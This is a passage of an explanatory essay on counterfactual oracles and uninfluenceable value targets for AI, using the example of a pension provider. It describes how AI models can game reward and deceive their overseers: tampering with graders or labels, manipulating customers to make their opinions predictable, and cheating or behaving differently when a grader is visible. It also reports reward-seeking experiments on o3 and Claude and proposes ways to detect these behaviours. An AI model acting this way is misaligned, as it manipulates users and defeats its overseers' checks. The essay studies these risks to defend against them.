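The guarantee also covers only the outputs, not their effects. A manipulative message is equally common in both groups, but it is harmless in the store and may harm a reader. Nor does the guarantee extend to next year's customers, who may differ from this year's. Dai relies on continued learning to handle such changes, but warns that a model built with current techniques might perform very badly, possibly in a harmful way, while it adjusts.

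Christiano thinks a full random draw is more than most applications need. He values it mainly because it shows that extreme cases have a solution that needs fairly few resources. He had worried that training involving people could only give a sophisticated AI hints about correct behaviour, not help define it. Thinking through this scheme largely removed the narrow version of that worry, though he considers many related issues open. A value target built from erased verdicts does use people to define correct behaviour, since their recorded choices determine the right answer.

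### A thousand labels from 100,000 questions

Suppose the provider handles 100,000 questions a year. An erasure rate of 1% yields 1,000 labelled cases and costs 1,000 customers the assistant's help. If 40% of them approve, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.015,$$

or about 1.5 percentage points. Halving it would take four times as many erasures.

That is good enough for a single average, but a value target usually must distinguish between people. If the provider divides its customers into 50 equal groups, each group supplies 20 labels and has a standard error of 11 points. A model can do better by applying what it learns about one group to similar groups, and developers can train it on older decisions first and then use the erased cases to correct it. They can also raise the erasure rate for uncommon cases. If self-employed customers ask 1% of the questions,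 they supply 10 labels at the normal rate, with a standard error of 15 points. Erasing 10% of their cases reduces this to 5 points and loses only 90 more answers. The rate may depend on the customer's file but not on the model's output, and the provider must give these cases a tenth of the normal weight when it calculates overall averages.

Changing preferences are harder to follow. Suppose support for the fund rises by one point a month. An average over the last $m$ months is then $m/2$ points out of date, and a shorter period contains fewer labels. At a 1% rate, with about 83 labels a month, the mean squared error in points is roughly

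$$\frac{m^2}{4} + \frac{28.8}{m},$$

which is lowest when $m$ is about 3.9.

| Erasure rate | Answers lost per year | Standard error if support is steady | Best averaging period if support is rising | Typical error if support is rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 4.9 points | 8.3 months | 7.2 points |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1.5 points | 3.9 months | 3.3 points |
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.5 points | 1.8 months | 1.6 points |

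When support is rising, ten times as many erasures only about halve the error. A learner that fits a trend would do better as long as the trend continued, and Christiano has such learners in mind. More erasures don't reduce the error caused by delayed verdicts. If customers fill in the form six months after the case, the newest label is for a six-month-old case, which puts a simple average another six points behind current support.

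For the pension provider, 1% seems a reasonable starting point. A rate of 0.1% gives too few labels to notice a change within the year, while 10% means withholding a lot of advice for a fairly small gain.

### Zero scores and skipped cases

Answers that are read earn a reward of zero, and Michaël Trazzi objected that these zeros could mislead the model. At a 1% erasure rate, 99 out of 100 entries in its history would pair an answer with a reward of zero, however good the answer was. Trazzi thought that the model would learn extremely slowly and might never arrive at the right answers. The simple fix is to leave the read cases out of training.

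Whether setting a case's error to zero differs from skipping the case depends on the training method. In supervised training the two are equivalent, because an error fixed at zero has no gradient and leaves the model unchanged. The developers only have to make sure they set the error to zero, not the label. If 99% of the labels were false zeros, the model would predict an approval rate of 0.4% instead of 40%.

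Trazzi's objection has more force in reinforcement learning. If the score is minus the squared error, the best possible score is zero, and every answer that people read gets zero. An algorithm that strengthens whatever scores above average would therefore strengthen almost all of these answers. This cancels out in the long run because good and bad answers get the same score, but meanwhile it adds a lot of noise.

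Suppose a learner has to choose between predicting 40% and 60% when the true rate is 40%. The expected scores in erased cases are −0.24 and −0.28. If the zeros from read cases count, the averages shrink to −0.0024 and −0.0028, and the learner has to try each answer about 38,000 times before the difference is twice its standard error. If it skips the read cases, it needs 48 erasures for each answer, or about 4,800 tries. Skipping is about eight times faster here. The experiment with 26 imaginary companies already used this fix.

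### Different aims with the same score

Dai originally argued that the oracle cannot cheat if a simple, secure program is the only thing that processes its output during training. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that the program is a physical thing, so a capable system could attack it. He argued that making the program harder to attack would still leave people running a system that looks for ways to hurt them.

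Dai replied that storing the output and applying a simple distance formula must at least make an attack much less likely. Another commenter noted that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model in small steps, does not favour such attacks. If a model tampers with the grader and gets an error of zero, it stops changing. Supervised training therefore has an advantage over reinforcement learning, which would reward the tampering and make it more common, but it would not remove the tendency.

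The discussion led Dai to distinguish two models that behave identically during training unless one of them tampers with something. One tries to minimize the actual distance between its prediction and the label, and the other tries to minimize the number the grader calculates. Researchers call the problem of getting the intended model inner alignment. Dai then noticed that even the first model could reduce the distance by changing the label. People need a model that minimizes the distance while reasoning as if it could not affect the label, even when it can. He called this a rather unnatural kind of agent and added a note to his post saying he had changed his mind.

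Each of the following aims leads to accurate predictions in ordinary erased cases.

| The model's aim | What it would do given the opportunity |
|---|---|
| Report its best estimate of the unaided verdict | Report the same estimate |
| Have its prediction match the recorded verdict | Influence the customer's decision |
| Keep the grader's calculated error low | Alter the grader or its records |
| Keep its total error low over many cases | Make customers' opinions more predictable |

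Rubi and Johannes give a reason to expect the first aim. All of these models must estimate the verdict, but a model with any other aim must also calculate how to gain from it. That extra calculation does not improve the training score, so the simplest model would leave it out. This argument is plausible for a model trained from scratch to predict verdicts, but weaker for a large language model that has already learned to pursue goals.

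### Whether training makes a model myopic

A myopic model lacks the fourth aim in the table. A commenter, Ofer, described a learning algorithm that tests one episode at a time and still fails to produce myopia. The algorithm completely randomizes a model's parameters whenever the model fails an episode and leaves them unchanged when it succeeds. After a very long time, the resulting model will probably be one that acts in ways that also help it succeed in later episodes.

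Dai answered that gradient descent works differently, because the gradient for one case moves the model away from parameters that increase the error in that case to reduce it later. Ofer accepted this for gradient descent, but thought the argument might still apply to evolutionary algorithms. Evan Hubinger, another commenter, was less reassured, suggesting that farsighted models may be easier to find in training. An agent that learns to plan across the steps of an episode might keep planning past the end of it, especially if the boundary is unclear. Supervised training on single predictions does less to encourage planning across steps, so this concern applies more to the planner than to the predictor.

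Rubi and Johannes consider myopia more likely than not, but add that no gradient pushes towards it and that nobody can yet guarantee it or test for it. They and Dai can both be right, although they seem to disagree. When support for the fund is 20%, the farsighted assistant described earlier forecasts 0%. This makes its expected error in each erased case 0.04 higher than necessary, so training pushes the forecast back towards 20%. But if the same assistant has not found a way to gain from later cases, it forecasts 20% like any myopic model, and training has no error to correct.

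Random erasure during real use has an advantage over training on old records because a farsighted model then has real opportunities to manipulate people. Each attempt has a 1% chance of becoming a training case, so the model would probably receive a correction within its first 100 attempts.

The developers can also undo this by how they choose between models. Suppose they give each of ten models a separate group of customers for a year and keep the model with the lowest error. A model that had made its customers' opinions uniform would be kept because those opinions are easier to predict, even though every score came from an erased case. The developers should instead compare all ten models on the same customers, so that more predictable opinions help every model equally.

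*Scheming AIs* (2023) warns against hastily inferring one kind of reward-seeking from another. Training directly pressures a model to do well within an episode, which is different from pressure to maximize reward over all time, and the model may not end up with reward as its goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that anyone who finds reward-seeking models plausible should also expect models with similar motives, which carry different risks. An assessor who looks only for an interest in the current score could miss these other motives.

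### Predicting without readers and ignoring readers

A model can correctly predict the world in which its answer goes unread and still use its answers to influence the real one. Rubi and Johannes compare this to a person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may choose an answer that will impress their friends. A consequence-blind model would not do this, because it ignores any effect of its answer.

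Erasure penalizes small errors very little. Suppose the provider's planner moves a customer's savings whenever predicted approval is above 50%. If a model estimates 49.5% but reports 50.5%, the planner moves the savings, while the model's expected squared error rises by only 0.0001. The provider would need about 10,000 erased cases to detect a one-point bias reliably. The score does not reward this error, but a bias from earlier training in favour of new funds would be enough to cause it. The provider could reduce the effect by picking the threshold at random between 40% and 60% for each customer. A one-point change would then alter only one decision in 20.

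Conversely, a model might predict the real world, including the people who read its forecasts, without recognising that those forecasts are its own. Rubi and Johannes think that such a model could still reach a self-confirming prediction by modelling a copy of itself, which models another copy, and so on. This is less worrying because the model would not have picked the prediction to achieve anything, but people still would not learn what verdict they would have reached unaided.

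### What current models pursue

These possibilities would matter less if training reliably produced models that did what developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests this by changing what models believe about their grader. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

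The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at any cost while the developer's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that the task required. The first copy should keep its promise more often than the second if the model follows its developers, and less often if it follows the grader.

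| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports, and in neutral choices such as single or double quotation marks. Preferences between authorities other than the grader changed much less during training. The versions of o3 came from a training run without safety training, so these figures do not apply to the model the public used.

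Reward-seeking is not necessarily a problem in a model that is scored only in erased cases. If the model cannot predict which cases will be drawn for erasure, it has to treat every answer as one that may be scored, and the best-scoring answer is an accurate prediction. Reward-seeking becomes dangerous if the model can recognise unscored cases, can attack the grader, or has false beliefs about it. If a late version of o3 believed that the provider's grader rewarded high approval rates, it might well report high approval rates. The provider should therefore check both what the grader rewards and what the model believes about the grader.

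Another experiment shows why the model must not recognise training cases. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes work by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who deliberately trained a version of Claude on tasks that invited cheating. It cheated on graded tasks but refused harmful requests in ordinary conversations, much like the normal model. It complied with such requests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. A model like this could behave differently in erased and read cases if it could tell them apart.

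In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not replicate the pattern that Højmark and colleagues found. Recent models also cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, in a benchmark of 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, although several other companies' models cheated more than 10% of the time. A low rate of cheating is weaker evidence against reward seeking than it looks, because a reward-seeking model that expects a penalty for cheating also has a reason not to cheat.

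Christiano is now much more worried about training in general than his early essays on oversight might suggest. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that current methods produce models that pursue high scores, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly.

### How traits spread without a reward

Training can also strengthen behaviour that no grader rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, from evolutionary biology, to predict how common a trait will become. In a simple simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of an action. Traits that happened to correlate with high quality still became more common, and those that correlated with low quality became rarer. If no output displayed a trait, training could not change how common it was.

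The pension assistant could pick up a habit of persuasion in this way. Suppose the model writes its prediction and its message together, and 10% of its outputs contain persuasive phrases. If these outputs come from more careful reasoning about customers, their predictions may have an average score of −0.20, compared with −0.25 for the rest. The covariance between persuasive phrasing and the score is

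$$0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.0045.$$

Because persuasive phrases happen to correlate with higher prediction scores, reinforcement learning would make them more common, even though nobody reads them in the scored cases. Erasure removes the reward for successful persuasion but not this accidental correlation. A separate model should therefore write the messages, so that the prediction score cannot affect their style.

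If a model would manipulate people only in a situation that never arises in an erased case, training on erased cases does not directly reduce that tendency.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick that works on one kind of task helps only there, while reasoning about the grader can help on every task. In the model, reward-seeking becomes dominant if there are enough different tasks, even if it is rare at first. The model assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over well between tasks. It leaves out any disadvantage of reasoning about the grader, which one commenter thought it should include.

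Predicting verdicts on pension funds is a narrow task, so training on erased cases should do little to make a model a general reward-seeker. But a provider would probably start with a model that had already gone through varied reinforcement learning, and 1,000 labels a year are unlikely to change its aims much. If possible, the provider should start with a model from before that reinforcement learning and use supervised training.

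### Checks for an assessor

An assessor can begin by comparing the erased outputs with the ones people read, but only after the verdicts are on record, because opening the store earlier would undo the erasure. The assessor gives a separate program 1,000 outputs of each kind in random order, along with the customers' files, and measures how often it identifies them correctly. It should be right about half of the time, and a rate above about 52% would suggest that the model can predict the draw. The test could miss rare exceptions, because a model that behaved differently in only 2% of the read cases would raise the program's accuracy by at most one point. A pass also would not mean that the messages are harmless, since they could be equally manipulative in both groups.

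Accuracy is easy to check because the model makes each prediction before the label exists, so every erased case can be used to test the model and then to train it. Among 200 customers with a predicted approval rate of 40%, about 66 to 94 should approve. But a model with any of the four aims in the table above can predict accurately, so this check does not show which aim it has.

To test whether the model takes account of its readers, the assessor can give it two copies of a file that differ only in whether the forecast will go to 10 people or 100,000. The customer's unaided verdict is the same either way, so the prediction should not change. If it does, the model is probably predicting the effects of its own forecast. If it does not, the model may still have recognised the test. Højmark and colleagues found that some models treated a conflict between a grader and a user in their instructions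 as a trap and chose the answer they thought the evaluator wanted.

The same problem affects tests that give the model a chance to cheat, such as a simulated system where it could edit the recorded verdicts. Such tests can detect some reward-seeking. In evaluations designed to measure it, versions of o3 looked for or read the grader in up to a third of cases. But a model that leaves the simulated records alone might still edit real ones.

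Changing the model's beliefs through training makes the test harder for it to recognise. The provider could train one copy on documents in which the grader scores predictions against verdicts customers give with the leaflet alone, while the provider wants to know what they think after a long meeting with an adviser. A second copy would learn the reverse. If both copies predict the verdicts the grader uses, the model is seeking reward. The assessor would first need to confirm that both copies remember the documents while making predictions, because a model that had forgotten what it read about the grader would pass. Højmark and colleagues found that recall was low in some settings.

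## Extending the target to values people would reach after long reflection

A pension customer who reads a leaflet and fills in a form may have thought about the question for ten minutes. Many people would rather have an AI serve the values they would hold after years of study and argument. The most ambitious value target is what people would conclude after long reflection without the AI's involvement. Erasure can provide this target when the reflection lasts about a week. Longer reflection needs other methods, and it raises the question of whether people should want the AI left out at all.

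### Asking what people would have written unaided

Wei Dai won the prize for the best question to a counterfactual oracle in Armstrong's 2019 contest. His entries ask the oracle for work that people would otherwise have to do themselves. In his entry about predicting posts on an AI safety forum, the researchers keep writing after an erasure. If there is no erasure, they immediately get something close to their own future work.

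In *Contest*, Dai extends the idea to newspapers and journals, but warns that the oracle could not predict a disaster that would destroy it or its scoring system. A value target would similarly leave out groups that quarrel and never reach a verdict, just as the pension example leaves out customers who don't return their forms.

The pension provider could build a value target this way by replacing the forum with a panel of twelve customers who question experts for a week and then write a recommendation. At an erasure rate of 1%, the panel meets for one question in 100 and the provider relies on predictions for the other 99, so the panel spends an average of about a hundredth of a week per question.

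The verdict can also come much later than the question. In Armstrong's example, a funder is choosing among a million research projects. The funder commits that, if an erasure occurs, they will pay two randomly chosen teams for a year and then compare the results. The funder's opinion after that comparison is the verdict. The oracle's task is to name the team that would most consistently beat a random rival.

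In Dai's committee entry, a machine carries out whatever actions the oracle predicts a committee would recommend. The committee may recommend asking the oracle further questions, which lets the committee reach a decision in stages.

1. It asks how it would score the consequences of some action. After an erasure, people carry out the action and the committee scores what happens.
2. It repeats this for other actions.
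3. It asks what it would recommend if it knew all these predicted scores. After an erasure, the members read the predictions and decide.

Dai describes the result as a kind of quantilizer, a system that picks from the better options on a list instead of searching without limit for the best one. But the committee has read the oracle's predictions by the time it decides, so its recommendation is no longer free of the oracle's influence. A single score per action gives the oracle little room to steer the members, much less than the written descriptions of consequences that Dai also considered.

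### Consulting the oracle on subquestions

Evan Hubinger's entry makes this kind of consultation systematic. After an erasure, a person answers the question and may put subquestions to the oracle along the way. A program then compares the person's answer with the oracle's hidden one:

$$L = d\big(H(Q \mid M),\, M(Q)\big).$$

Here $M(Q)$ is the oracle's answer to the question $Q$, $H(Q \mid M)$ is the answer of a person who can ask the oracle anything except $Q$, and $d$ measures how much two texts differ. The oracle tries to minimize the loss $L$. The same rules apply to subquestions, which have their own erasures.

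This lets a short case stand in for a long reflection. Suppose the person has one day and can ask the oracle ten subquestions, and the oracle answers each one as a person would if they also had one day and ten subquestions. With four levels of subquestions, the whole tree represents $1 + 10 + 100 + 1{,}000 + 10{,}000 = 11{,}111$ days of thought, or about 30 years. If the oracle answers all of the subquestions, an erased case still takes only one day.

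Dai asked whether this again lets the oracle influence what it predicts. The person reads the oracle's answers to the subquestions, and the oracle might choose those answers to make the main answer easier to predict. Christiano replied that each answer earns a score only for its own question, so an oracle that maximizes that score has no reason to use one answer to raise the score of another. An oracle that also tried to raise its scores on other questions would cause trouble even without subquestions, because it could use one answer to make the next question easier.

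Dai then suggested two ways subquestions could still make things worse. First, an oracle working on the main question might simulate the oracle that answers a subquestion. If the oracle answering the subquestion suspects it is in such a simulation, it may give whatever answer the simulator rewards. Second, an oracle might aim to do well on a fixed range of questions. When people ask questions one after another, manipulation can change which questions come up, but it doesn't improve the oracle's performance on any given question. With subquestions, manipulation does improve performance, because the right answer to the main question depends on what the oracle has told the person.

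Christiano thought arguments about incentives were the wrong approach because they do not show what training will produce. He preferred to ask which models are possible and which of them training would select. He found it hard to see why subquestions would matter if training picks whichever model predicts most accurately in erased cases.

One of Hubinger's proposed repairs supports Christiano's point. Hubinger suggested subtracting from each answer's loss the average loss of the other answers in the tree, much as joint scoring does. He then noted that the subtracted amount does not depend on the answer, so gradient descent would adjust the model the same way as before. The repair changes the incentives of a model that already tries to minimize the loss, but it does not change which model training produces.

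Even so, Dai was right to worry about the target. Another commenter pointed out that the oracle could answer every question with a convincing argument for repeating that argument. Each reader would copy it, so the oracle's answer would match the reader's perfectly every time. Even a myopic oracle could get stuck giving this answer, because it would be the best prediction for each question taken separately.

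How serious this is depends on how far people defer to the oracle. Suppose a person would give a plan the mark $u$ unaided, but after consulting the oracle gives its mark a weight of $w$ and their own a weight of $1 - w$. If the oracle adds a small error $e$ to each prediction, its marks settle at the value $m$ that satisfies

$$m = (1 - w)\,u + w\,m + e, \quad\text{so}\quad m = u + \frac{e}{1 - w}.$$

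With an error of 0.1 and a weight of 0.9, the mark ends up one point too high. If people defer completely and the oracle makes no errors, any mark it gives will match their judgment because they adopt it.

Limiting the depth removes the self-confirming answers. At the lowest level people answer without help, so the best prediction there depends only on them. That prediction determines the best predictions one level up, and so on to the top. With four levels above the lowest, the error in the example falls from 1 point to about 0.4. The target is then the conclusion a large number of people would reach by dividing up the work, provided that the oracle predicts each of them accurately and has no other aim.

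The more cautious option, scoring an answer only if erasures also hide all of the subquestions' answers, defeats the purpose. Dai objected that people would then have to work through the whole tree themselves, which in this example would take 11,111 days of work for a single score. He saw no advantage in this over asking what some people would write after thinking normally for a while, and Hubinger accepted the point.

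### When one case takes thirty years

Dividing a question among people who each have one day can't fully replace having one group think about it for 30 years, because some changes of mind come only with experience, such as raising children or growing old. If the provider wants to know what a panel would conclude after 30 years, an erasure today won't produce the first verdict for 30 years, and by then many of the customers it was meant to serve will have retired or died.

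The panel would also have to stay free of the system's influence throughout. If the chance of influence is 2% a year, a ten-year panel has an 82% chance of remaining unaffected and a 30-year panel has a 55% chance.

The scoring also fails, because Armstrong's contest rules require the oracle to receive its reward by the end of the episode, so someone has to estimate any outcome still unknown by then. Suppose 40% of a panel supports a plan at first, 45% supports it after a year, and 70% would support it after 30 years. An oracle scored after one year on the panel's view at that time should answer 45%. If the score instead depends on the panel's guess about its eventual view, the oracle predicts that guess. Keeping the episode open for 30 years would avoid the estimate, but would leave the grader and the stored answer exposed to tampering throughout.

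Some proposals involve centuries of reflection or people with abilities that nobody has. No draw can produce such a case, so the system has to model it, and small errors in the model may grow. For example, if the effect of a slight difference in what people read or whom they meet doubles every year, it will be about a billion times larger after 30 years.

The provider could partly check a predictor of long reflection by training it on panels that reflect for a day or a week and testing it on panels that reflect for a year. If it failed, it would be a poor guide to 30 years of reflection. Passing would be weaker evidence, because a year may not include the kinds of experience that change people's values most.

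### Defining a reflection that never takes place

Two proposals try to define the reflection exactly, since nobody will observe it. The earlier one is Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to work out its goal instead of stating the goal directly. Christiano did not think his version solved the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

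As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) explains, the proposal starts with a mathematical model of one human brain. It then specifies an environment in which this brain would spend centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's goal is whatever utility function, or formula for ranking outcomes, the brain finally settles on:

$$U = P(b, e, t),$$

where $P$ is a fixed program, $b$ the brain model, $e$ the environment and $t$ the time allowed. Nobody has to run the program. The number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$ is also perfectly definite although nobody can count them, and the AI would have to estimate $U$ in the same spirit.

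The uninfluenced world here is a simulation that takes no input from the AI. The AI's reasoning could still affect its own goal if the simulated person tried to predict the AI's behaviour, or built a copy of it to help with the thinking. The person would have to avoid doing either until they understood how to involve the AI safely.

A simulated person who has spent centuries alone in a machine is very unlike anyone alive, and may reach conclusions that real people would reject. An AI that is good at acting in the world might be bad at reasoning about such an abstract program. A later formulation therefore replaces the simulated person with people in possible futures of the real world, where an AI protects them while they think. The AI predicts what they would say they want, and tries a different future if it cannot provide that. But people who regretted how their future had turned out might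 not admit it, because the AI would then choose a future in which they did not exist.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* also objects that the technical choices hide moral ones. For example, a designer might leave hunger out of the model because hungry people think less clearly and are less generous, but the ability to feel hunger may be part of what makes people care about others who suffer. Similarly, the question "what is right and wrong?" becomes "how long do we run the simulation?", and people have no useful intuitions about that.

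Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, replaces the simulated centuries with a real day. It works as follows.

1. A computer generates a large file of random data, called the question, and shows it to a user.
2. The user thinks for a day and sends back a file, called the answer.
3. Only then does the AI start to pursue a goal. The goal depends on what the user would have answered if the question file had contained something else, such as a request to say what the AI's goal should be.

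The random file works like an address. It is so long that it almost certainly occurs nowhere else, so the AI can use it to identify this user on this day. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, describe the replacement with two programs. One program, $f$, splits the state of the world $\omega$ into the question $q$ and everything else, $\tau$. The other, $g$, puts them back together with a new question $q'$:

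$$f(\omega) = (q, \tau), \qquad \omega' = g(q', \tau).$$

The AI looks for the answer in the future of $\omega'$. Many pairs of programs would do this, so the definition gives more weight to pairs that are simple and quick to run. The answer must also include a code calculated from its own text and the new question, so an unrelated file is very unlikely to be mistaken for it. The AI then treats the answer as a piece of mathematics that scores its possible actions.

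The user can extend the reflection by answering with a formula that includes another counterfactual question. This second question could contain notes on the first day's progress and a request to continue. A chain of 10,000 such one-day questions gives 27 years of work, although the user starts each day with no memory of the others and has only the notes to work from. *The QACI alignment plan table of contents* lists the proposal as a way to implement long reflection.

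Each question replays the same day, so a longer chain does not give the outside world more time to build a hostile AI, whereas a chain of messages from later and later weeks would. The user could still build one by passing software along in the notes. An accident, such as something falling on the keyboard, could also ruin the chain. If each day has a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an error, a chain of 10,000 days has only a 37% chance of surviving. Running many slightly different versions of each day and discarding the outliers would help with accidents, but not with a mistake that every version makes.

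The AI cannot change what happened on the real day, because that day ended before the AI began to pursue its goal. On the counterfactual day, however, a user who opens the file can infer that the situation is hypothetical, because the file contains a readable question instead of the meaningless noise in the real file. This might make the user more careful or more reckless.

Both proposals also need an AI that reliably pursues a goal written as mathematics. The experiments on reward-seeking suggest that, with current training, developers cannot be sure of giving a model even a much simpler goal.

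### Four worlds without the system's influence

Every version of this target assumes a world in which the system has not influenced people, but that world differs between versions. Rubi and Johannes discuss several such worlds for oracles, and the table applies them to a value target.

| World | Influence it removes | Can people score predictions about it? | Distance from our world |
|---|---|---|---|
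| Nobody reads this answer | This answer only | Yes, with random erasures | Very small |
| Nobody ever switched this system on | All of this system's answers, but not those of other AI systems | Only roughly, with people who have never used it | Small at first, but grows with use |
| Nobody can build AI | All influence from AI | No | Very large |
| A simple fixed predictor takes the system's place | The system's choice of what to tell people, for as long as the replacement lasts | Yes, if people see the simple prediction after an erasure | Small |

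The choice can change the target a lot. For the pension customers who had read 20 messages, support for the new fund is 71% in the first world in the table and 20% in the second.

If an oracle receives an important question and must answer as if it did not exist, it can infer that people badly want an answer and will build another oracle to get one. Rubi and Johannes point out that it then has to predict the second oracle's answer. The second oracle has to predict a third's, and so on until the answers reach a fixed point, which is again a self-confirming prediction.

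A world where nobody can build AI avoids this, but someone has to decide what counts as AI. Many existing systems make predictions, and people can produce self-confirming predictions without machines, as they do in asset bubbles. Some questions that matter in our world would also not arise there. Rubi and Johannes think its researchers might still do useful work on AI safety, but would not produce good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI. Because nobody can check predictions about this world, training may favour an easily predicted version of it over an accurate one.

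QACI fits the second row of the table, since its reflection happens before the AI starts pursuing a goal. Indirect normativity is closer to the third row, although its designers can put whatever they like in the simulated environment.

For reflections that people could carry out, the fixed predictor looks like the best compromise. A panel could use a reference library, or even an AI model that nobody updates during the reflection. These tools would influence the panel, but the system that serves the target could not adjust them in its favor. The designers would have to choose the tools without that system's help, because otherwise it could shape the target by influencing their choice.

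### Whether people should want the AI left out

One reason to leave the AI out is that good persuasion is hard to tell from bad. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, notes that most people accept a pleasant ten-minute conversation and object to brainwashing, and asks what happens when the two are the same thing. *On the limits of idealized values* considers a possible test, which is to distrust any method of persuasion that would have worked whatever its message. But this test would also count against people's attachment to their home town, since they would have become attached to a different one if they had grown up there. Other messages may work only because of their content, so the test would not flag them. The essay imagines a novel, free of factual and logical errors, that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who has not read it may regard it as brainwashing,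 while a converted reader sees it as a source of insight.

Excluding the AI avoids having to make this judgement. People would still persuade each other, sometimes badly, but the AI, which gains from an easy target, could not take part in choosing it. This is a strong argument for excluding the AI as a safeguard, but it does not follow that people's unaided conclusions are their true values.

*Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* cites a 1950 survey that asked Americans about foreign journalists working in the US and American journalists working abroad. The answers depended heavily on which question came first.

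| | Communist journalists should be free to report from the United States | American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Question about communist journalists first | 36% | 66% |
| Question about American journalists first | 73% | 90% |

No AI influenced these people, but there is still no single figure for what they thought about communist journalists. A designer could define the target using either question order. Both definitions would be uninfluenceable, but they would lead to opposite policies. According to the essay, making human values rigorous is itself a choice based on values. In its example, whether the way people behave when drunk reveals what they really value depends on whether you want it to.

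*On the limits of idealized values* argues that the values a person reaches after long reflection could depend on the order in which they read the same books and had the same experiences. It considers several procedures for singling out one result as correct and finds problems with each. Complete information does not resolve a conflict between two things a person cares about. Relying on people's current views about how to reflect gives those views an unexplained authority over everything else they care about. Relying on the views they would have after reflection is circular, because a process that brainwashed them could also leave them approving of it.

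The essay allows that most reflection procedures might lead to similar conclusions. But an extremely well-informed version of a person might want a world that the person finds incomprehensible, and the person would have no independent way to tell whether that wish was wise or mistaken.

A commenter on *Uninfluenceable learning agents* thinks that if people trust a process of reflection enough to let it decide what is valuable, they could just as well ask it what the AI should do, because the two questions are about equally hard. Dai's committee is asked directly what the AI should do, which has the advantage that people can score a recommendation about next week's action. In the same discussion, another commenter asks why anyone should care about the outcome of a long reflection unless they already value it. The reply is that people can care now about reflecting well without yet having the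 values that reflection would produce.

Some people would want an AI's arguments to count in their reflection. *normative extrapolated volition* discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and understood themselves better. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Someone who campaigns against green shoes might stop after a printout of their emotions showed how much they resented people who wear green shoes. An AI could be very good at making such printouts. If people would welcome this help, reflection without it leaves out something they value, just as erasing a sales pitch removes its true information about fees.

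One way to reconcile the two sides is to have people reflect in two stages. They would first decide, without the AI, on what terms they would hear its arguments. They might allow it to supply facts that others had checked, or require a second AI to argue the opposite case. They would then continue reflecting with the AI's help on those terms. This still gives special authority to their initial views about how to reflect, but those views would at least be their own, and the AI could not gain by changing them.

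Designers can also avoid relying on a single counterfactual by working out the target in several uninfluenced worlds and letting the AI act only where the results agree. In the 1950 survey, whichever question came first, a majority supported American journalists' freedom to report, so an AI could act on that view. Support for giving communist journalists the same freedom was 36% in one order and 73% in the other. The average is 54.5%, a majority, but the order of the questions decided the result, so the AI should leave that issue to people.
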